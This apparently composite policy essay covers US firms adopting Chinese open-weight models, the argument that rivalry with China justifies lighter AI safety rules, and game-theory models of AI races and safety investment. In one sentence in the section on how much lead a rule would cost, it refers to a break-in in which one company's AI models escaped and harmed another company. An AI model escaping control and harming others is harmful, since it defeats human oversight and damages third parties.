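Anysphere took Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code and sold the result as Composer 2. 王 (2026) reports in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* that a developer found the Kimi model's name in Cursor's API logs within 24 hours of the launch. 王 adds that the legal software company Harvey and the information company Thomson Reuters have also moved to Chinese open-weight models as the base for their own.

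### One month of customer service at four prices

Companies most often give low cost as their reason, and published prices allow a rough check. A company that answers 80,000 customers a day, as Airbnb's assistant does, and writes 500 tokens (around 375 words) to each would produce 1.2 billion output tokens in 30 days. The prices below come from 凤凰网科技's summary of Hugging Face's November report and from 龙.

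| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly cost of output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $60,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $30,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | $6,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | $4.40 | $5,280 |

GLM-5.2 costs about an eleventh as much as Claude Fable 5, a saving of $54,720 a month. Compared with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, it saves $720 a month. The saving depends almost entirely on which American model the company would otherwise have used, and few companies need the most expensive one for tasks like explaining a refund.

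The example leaves out input, meaning the customer's message and any documents sent with it. This omission would be serious for an agent, because input made up 99% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter in October. A company that self-hosts GLM-5.2 would pay for hardware and engineers instead of tokens.

The models also differ in quality. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing a web page in one attempt, but it is not as strong overall. On Artificial Analysis' October index, the best downloadable Chinese models scored 32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. USCC compared the prices of two models that had the same score on an earlier version of the index in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, with input and output combined, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. That fourfold difference is large, but much smaller than the elevenfold one in the table.

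### Fear of depending on American suppliers

Even $54,720 a month is a small sum for a company of Airbnb's size, so price probably isn't the only reason. The House chairmen acknowledged others in a July letter to DoorDash. They listed greater customisation and a way to avoid relying on "a small number of proprietary model providers" (quoted in House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

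Events in 2026 gave companies grounds for that worry. On June 12, according to 王, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly establish every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide for 18 days. Its other models kept working, but businesses that relied on those two lost them without warning. Later in the year, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor's access to its models, according to iTnews' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for Cursor*.

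王 quotes Thomson Reuters' head of technology, who compared calling another company's model through an API to renting a house, and training your own to buying one. Downloading a Chinese model makes these companies less dependent on a supplier, but the House chairmen see it as the beginning of dependence on China.

### What can tie a user to a free model

A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it, because nobody can withdraw the copy. It may still need the developer for updates, since a model without them soon falls behind its competitors. The company may also have trained the model on its own data and adapted its software to the model's behavior, and it would have to repeat some of that work to switch to another model family.

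The chairmen believe Beijing is counting on such ties. Their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "low-cost technology exports" combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

So far, users of open-weight models have switched developers easily. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. A year later Llama's share was zero, and DeepSeek and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had the largest shares. Switching is easier because common programs for running models work with many model families, and DeepSeek's API follows the format of OpenAI's, so a customer can often switch by changing a few lines of code.

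Developers who adapt models have been slower to switch. Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, although Meta had released few models in the previous year. This fits the idea that retraining a model ties developers to it more strongly than sending it requests does.

Easy switching protects users against any one Chinese company, but less against China as a whole. Most of the developers whose models replaced Llama were Chinese. Beijing's draft export controls would make it easier to restrict new releases from all of them. If it did, users would have to turn to weaker American models or more expensive closed ones.

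Some of those American models also have Chinese origins. 腾讯科技 reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the few exceptions. Similarly, in India, Sarvam, the start-up the government chose to build a sovereign model, met a backlash in November when it began reselling DeepSeek (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

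### New licence terms for large companies

A licence can make a company dependent on a model's developer even when the model is free to download. The House chairmen warn that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer.

Kimi K2.5's licence was less restrictive. According to 王, it requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor was earning about $167 million a month, over eight times the revenue threshold, but it displayed only the name Composer 2. Whether Anysphere broke the licence depends on any separate agreement it had with Moonshot.

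Such terms have also appeared in American licences, and are not yet standard in China. Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Hugging Face's summer report found that more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences.

A company that downloaded a model under a permissive licence can also generally keep using that version on the original terms, even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. The new terms apply when the company wants the next version, and by then it may have customers who expect its product to keep improving. The developer's bargaining power depends on how much better its new model is than the free alternatives, so competition among Chinese developers currently keeps that power weak.

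### The cost of replacing a model and a telephone network

Rough removal costs help assess the chairmen's comparison with Huawei. The American programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment cost about $5 billion for 126 carriers, or roughly $40 million each. Replacing a model would cost a company $750,000 if the work took six months, DoorDash's longest estimate, and required five full-time engineers who each cost $300,000 a year.

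The number of engineers and their cost are assumptions, but even a team ten times larger would cost less than an average carrier's replacement.

The total could be much larger. Many more companies may use Chinese models than the 126 carriers that had to replace equipment, though nobody knows how many. A company that switches to a more expensive American model also pays the higher price every month. In the customer-service example, replacing GLM-5.2 with Claude Fable 5 would add about $657,000 a year, nearly as much as the one-off engineering work. A late ban on Chinese models could therefore be expensive, mainly because users would have to pay more for the replacements.

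### What the bans changed

Good measurements of how the DeepSeek bans affected use are hard to find. The figures that do exist are easy to misread.

South Korea shows why simply comparing use before and after a ban is unreliable. IGAWorks, a Korean company that measures app use, counted about 190,000 daily users of DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and about 75,000 on February 4. Government ministries blocked the app on work computers in the days that followed, and DeepSeek suspended downloads on February 15. More than half of the daily users had therefore stopped using it before either restriction. Some had probably satisfied their curiosity, and others may have read about the privacy concerns.

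**Italy** provides better evidence, but about a different chatbot. When its privacy regulator took ChatGPT offline in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe. In their first study, of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of one such tool, Tor. Their later study, of more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

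The two studies disagree about productivity, but the rise in workarounds suggests that a national block on a popular chatbot does not stop everyone from using it. A ban on official devices is easier to enforce because the employer controls them. However, an official can still open the app on a private phone and type in a memo, which sends the text to China.

The Homeland Security order had no visible effect on DeepSeek's wider popularity. Yicai Global reported that by November 22, two DeepSeek models had ranked first and second on OpenRouter for five straight weeks, which means the run began the week the government published the order. But the order applies only to federal agencies and their suppliers, so these rankings cannot show whether it worked.

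Political pressure may discourage companies from using Chinese models even where the formal rules allow them. According to Constantin, Anysphere told the House committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, although no law required it to. It has not set a timetable. Anysphere now belongs to SpaceX, a major federal contractor, which gives it a stronger reason to drop the models than most start-ups have.

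A wider ban would presumably have larger effects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that the American companies opposing such a ban in July warned it would kill hundreds of start-ups. Those companies had an interest in the outcome, and nobody has tested their prediction.

### Do users move to other Chinese models?

An order that names only DeepSeek leaves users free to choose Qwen, Kimi or GLM. The House investigation shows that switching would be easy, since DoorDash alone had tried models from at least six Chinese developers. But it does not show that a ban caused anyone to switch, because none of the bans on official devices applied to the three companies' ordinary business.

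A proper test would compare similar groups of officials with and without a ban. Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025, so researchers could compare its network records with those of a similar state that had no ban. Suppose the share of work computers connecting to DeepSeek fell from 6% to 1% in Virginia and from 6% to 4% in the other state. The ban would account for three percentage points of Virginia's five-point fall, provided that use would otherwise have fallen by the same amount in both states.

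The researchers would need the same figures for other Chinese chatbots. If use of those chatbots rose by two points more in Virginia than in the other state, much of the ban's effect would have been to move officials from one Chinese company to another. The researchers could also survey officials about their use of chatbots on private phones, which the network records would miss. Agencies covered by the federal order could supply similar data, including data on any Chinese models that American cloud companies host for them.

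Derivative models would be the hardest to count. Lambert and Brand identify them by a label that records which model a developer started from, so their data omit derivatives that companies never publish. For those, network records would show only a connection to an American vendor. Composer 2's origin was discovered because its maker had left the Kimi name in a log. If a vendor removed such traces, an agency could report full compliance with a ban on Chinese models while still using one.

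## Does rivalry with China justify lighter safety rules?

The rivalry also affects the rules for AI that Americans build themselves. Many officials and technology executives argue that the United States cannot afford strict safety rules while China is close behind. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leading in AI brings great military and economic advantages.
2. Safety rules slow development appreciably.
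3. China will not bind itself to similar rules.
4. The United States should therefore regulate its AI companies less than it otherwise would.

### The argument in its supporters' words

The investor Marc Andreessen stated the first premise bluntly when he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some people who are very worried about AI's dangers agree about the stakes. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned the US Senate in 2023 of grave threats from AI within two to three years. Amodei also said that an American pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values".

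Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The third premise is that China would not restrict its own AI companies in the same way. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, added it on January 27, 2025, the day DeepSeek's success sent technology shares down. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model showed the AI race would be very competitive and that President Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's AI order. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that China obviously would not.

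R1 supports Sacks's view that the race is close, but it is poor evidence that Biden's order held American companies back. The order mainly required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release it. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3, the basis for R1, with about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. An American company that built the same model would not have had to report it. Sacks would have a stronger argument if he meant that companies feared stricter rules would follow.

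### Its use against state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but this does not show that the warning about China worked, because he mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

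In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose to China without the ban. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead".

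The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That September, California enacted a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The argument has therefore had more success with the president than with legislators.

### The order that Trump postponed in May 2026

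On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that dealt mostly with the government's own defences against hacking. Another part would have let developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected partners could find and fix security flaws that the model might exploit. The scheme was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out any compulsory licence.

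Concern about keeping the US lead over China helped delay Trump's AI executive order, by his own account. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks had called him that morning and, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico, feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice. But a source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Some in the industry also questioned why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws.

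The delay lasted 12 days. On June 2 the White House issued a new version, which asks companies for up to 30 days of government testing before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Sacks and his allies did not stop the order, but the testing period in the final version was a third as long as in the earlier one.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the original draft but accept that the 90 days put a participating company at a real disadvantage, because it releases its model later than a company that does not take part. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, perhaps more than the government's testers could handle. They mainly reply that the government will want early access anyway. Without settled rules, they argue,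 it will get it through private deals, and it may impose much harsher rules in a panic after a serious attack.

### How much of the lead a rule would cost

Abiri doubts that the American lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safeguards. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

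These figures exaggerate how far China caught up. MMLU had become easy for the best models from both countries, so it could no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's longer record shows an average gap of seven months, which suggests that American companies have a short lead but keep renewing it. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that in June 2026 Sacks himself put the lead at six to nine months.

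A rough calculation shows how much of the American lead over China different safety rules could use up. It assumes that the lead is seven months, that review delays every American release for the whole review period, and that Chinese releases face no delay.

| Rule | Longest delay to a release | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the government, as under Biden's order | None | 7 months |
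| Testing under the June 2026 order | 30 days | About 6 months |
| Testing under the May 2026 draft | 90 days | About 4 months |
| A review as long as the recent median for a new American drug | 9.9 months | None, and China leads by about 3 months |

The loss would not grow with each release, because a company can train its next model while the government tests the current one. It might also be smaller than the estimate in the table, because companies already test their models before release and some of the government's work could happen at the same time. Chinese developers that learn from American models' outputs would also have to wait. A rule that slowed the research itself would be more serious. If it made progress 10% slower, the United States would lose more than a month of its lead every year.

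The second premise is therefore true of some rules and nearly false of others. Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He notes that the median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and that British financial firms that completed a supervised trial of new products attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Neither example proves much about AI. Even a 9.9-month review is longer than the whole American lead, and the British firms that completed the trial may have been better to begin with. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing a study that put the cost of the Dodd-Frank banking law at more than $50 billion a year.

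The value of a lead in AI depends on how the country uses it. A US lead gives American banks and software companies a head start on fixing security flaws, and the early testing that Sacks opposed was meant to start that work sooner. A lead would be far more valuable if AI that improves AI let the leader widen the gap permanently, but so far the gap with Chinese companies has stayed fairly constant.

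Some safety rules would also benefit Americans whatever China does. In the Hugging Face break-in, one American company's models escaped and harmed another American company. A rule that prevents such an escape protects the country that adopts it, even if China never does. Unilateral rules protect less against dangers that any country's models could create, such as help with biological weapons, because an attacker could use a Chinese model instead.

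### What China's own rules cover

In answering "Obviously not," Sacks overlooked the binding rules China already had. The security assessments and registration that keep American chatbots out of China have also applied to Chinese companies since August 2023, and have slowed them. According to Abiri, the rules held back Baidu's ERNIE chatbot for about six months. The process then sped up. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

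Rivalry has influenced Chinese regulation as well. Regulators dropped a broad licensing requirement from the 2023 draft, along with an accuracy requirement that developers could hardly have met, but they kept the political controls. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted by Abiri, believes that Beijing's lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones.

China's rules deal much more thoroughly with political content than with catastrophic risk:

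| Chinese measure | Status | Political content | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding for services offered to the public | Requires "core socialist values" | No specific test |
| Technical standard, February 2024 | Regulators use it when registering services | Sets pass marks for answers and refusals | Mentions weapons, deception and self-copying, without a pass mark |
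| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | Voluntary | Covers it | Covers weapons and loss of human control |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Not final | Not their purpose | Would limit exports of some hacking tools |

The binding rules do not cover internal use, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model for itself without undergoing the assessment. Registration also seems to do little to prevent misuse, since DeepSeek's models readily obeyed malicious requests in CAISI's tests.

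The third premise is wrong as a general claim, because Chinese companies bear regulatory costs that American ones do not. It is more accurate for the dangers that most concern safety researchers. Beijing has addressed those mainly through guidance, but so has Washington.

China's behaviour may also depend partly on what the United States does. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race makes cooperation look like a concession and encourages both governments to treat even precautions as hostile moves. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it suggests that Americans who assume China will never accept limits may make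 China less likely to accept them.

### Who spread the idea of a race

Transformer traces American fears of an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a huge state effort to build AI as capable as people. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

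Technology companies also cited rivalry with China to oppose laws that had little to do with AI safety. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, his notes included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. In 2021 an industry association argued that proposed competition laws would threaten national security, and 12 former security officials signed a similar letter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a Politico investigation that linked all 12 to organisations connected to or funded by large technology companies.

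The same companies later applied the argument to AI. OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies it believes would help China gain "global AI superiority".

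This history is a reason to check the companies' claims carefully, but it does not refute them. A chip maker that profits from fear of China could still be right about how quickly China is advancing. Transformer accepts that some supporters of the argument are sincere. Critics of the argument can have interests too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

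Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow its AI development as a precaution, although he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Altman, who also slowed OpenAI's work, wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump's allies still dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

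### What voters prefer, and how wording changes the answer

Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Among Republicans, supporters of stricter rules outnumbered opponents. The firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when it asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. But most voters in that survey also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China down.

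In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group founded by Newt Gingrich, support for allowing rapid AI development rose after pollsters raised the subject of China. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then asked about the danger of the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI and whether respondents trusted the party to keep an agreement. When they repeated the original question, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred allowing rapid development.

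The warning about China changed some minds, but supporters of limits still outnumbered supporters of speed. The group did not compare respondents with people who heard no warning, so some of the change may have come from being asked twice.

An experiment in June 2018 avoided that problem by assigning messages at random. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

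- A security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to people to use AI for the good of all.

Everyone then rated two statements. On average, people weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race", and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

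Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably increase agreement. This seems to conflict with the Gingrich group's poll, but everyone in the experiment had already read about an arms race, so the official's message may have added little. The experiment measured views on military spending and cooperation, not on safety rules for companies.

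Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested attitudes to regulation without mentioning the rivalry. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI policies and asked which they preferred. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety ahead of innovation. The preference among the 2,012 US participants was one of the strongest of any country surveyed. The 2,036 participants in China also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too weak to be statistically significant.

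These surveys suggest that when a politician supports safety rules and an opponent brings up China, voters will not automatically favor faster AI development. They do not show whether the case for deregulation is sound, because voters can misjudge a rule's downsides.

### Movement in both directions since September 2026

Trump continued to use the argument in September 2026. He played down the need for checks on AI because he did not want to give up the American edge, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In Ireland that month, he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

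Less than two weeks later, he and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Xiao recommends much the same modest steps, which do not require either country to slow down.

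Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither agreement includes a way for outsiders to check whether the armed forces comply.

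AI companies joined Trump on September 29 in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. A separate draft order to create a self-regulatory body for the companies with the most advanced models had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

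The administration therefore no longer treats every safety measure as helping China. It has accepted testing, audits and talks with Beijing, but it has kept participation voluntary for companies. A company that believes a rival is about to overtake it can still cut back on its commitments without breaking federal law.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement on November 30, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so domestic rules may have to wait for the negotiations. American opponents of regulation would find their third premise much weaker if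 Beijing accepted independent checks on its most capable models, but they would have better evidence for it than they have now if Beijing refused while Washington accepted.

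## What theoretical models say about races and safety investment

People who call for speed and people who warn of a race both make assumptions about how each side will respond to the other. Economists and philosophers have turned such assumptions into mathematical models. Each player in a model, such as a company or a country, has a set of choices and a payoff for every outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The models help researchers work out what follows from an assumption and which assumptions matter most, but they cannot measure how dangerous AI is, because the danger is one of the numbers the modeller puts in.

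### A leader, a follower and a choice of safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the best-known model of an AI race, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
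- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

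Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of its closest follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The leader's choice then follows in four steps:

1. If the follower undercuts the leader, its AI is safe with a probability of almost s − Δ, so its expected payoff is almost s − Δ.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
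3. The leader is secure as long as s(1 − e) is at least as large as s − Δ.
4. The leader wants its AI to be as safe as possible, so it raises s until the two sides are equal. From s(1 − e) = s − Δ it follows that se = Δ, and therefore s = Δ/e. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

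| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether or not it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

The lead is the same in every row, but the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead only when the follower cares little about losing. A follower that cares a lot about losing will take large safety risks to win, so the leader has to give up precautions of its own to stay ahead.

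The race also leaves the firms themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and adds a formula for each firm's average payoff. With two firms, full enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the winner's AI is safe a third of the time, and each firm's expected payoff is one sixth. If both firms could bind themselves to complete safety, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of one half. Without a binding promise, the firm that is behind would cut its precautions to win.

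### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and his co-authors worked out the chance of disaster for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. With μ = 1, their formulas give:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
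|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and μ is large. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety under these conditions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

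More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Whether knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on the parameter values. Knowing everyone's is safer at e = 0.5 in the table, but more dangerous at full enmity with two teams and μ = 2 (42% against 33%).

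Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot react afterwards. A team can therefore use information to learn that it is behind, but not to catch a rival breaking a promise. Because the model leaves out this second use, its result does not show that governments should keep their AI programmes secret.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can at any moment change how fast they develop AI. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and public institutions, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the best AI is at or below the threshold, but when it is above, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

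The alternative to racing is what they call pacing, in which the firms let their AI improve only as fast as the threshold rises. Which of the two is an equilibrium depends on four quantities:

- λ is the risk of disaster per unit of time when both firms race.
- g is the speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development.
- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
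- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability.

If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below this amount, the firms lose less from the danger than they would from the slower growth under pacing, so they race. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. When λ is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, since a firm would slow down even if its rival did not. Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

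Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3. The outcome then depends on how quickly safety improves:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Racing is the only equilibrium below | Racing breaks down above | Result at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety research can therefore stop a race even if the danger above the threshold stays the same, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. But pacing has to start before AI gets too far ahead of safety. After that, the leader keeps racing because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

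In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing, although two level firms would both do better if they slowed down together.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could break a tacit agreement and build a lead before its rival noticed. With α and β unchanged, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, firms can sustain pacing only if they see each other's new models within 0.09 units of time. At λ = 0.9, the delay can be as long as 0.61 units, because a firm has more to lose from restarting the race.

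More information helps in the newer model, whereas it increased the danger in the older one. Firms in the newer model can respond to cheating by racing again, but only if they can see it. The assumption that they can respond is more realistic for a long contest, because real companies and governments revise their plans all the time. The older model may fit a final sprint, when nobody has time to react.

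### The prize and the shared danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely once someone succeeds in building AGI. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can help in some of the cases studied.

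Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate pressures on a company. In the model, three laboratories develop AI from the point at which it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the pace for all three in their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

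Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. For racing laboratories, the answer is about 8.3% a month, made up of three parts:

| Source of pressure | Why it encourages speed | Size, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Money is worth more if it comes sooner | 0.25 |
| Shared danger | Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds | 0.50 |
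| Contest for the prize | An earlier arrival improves its odds of leading the market | 7.5 |

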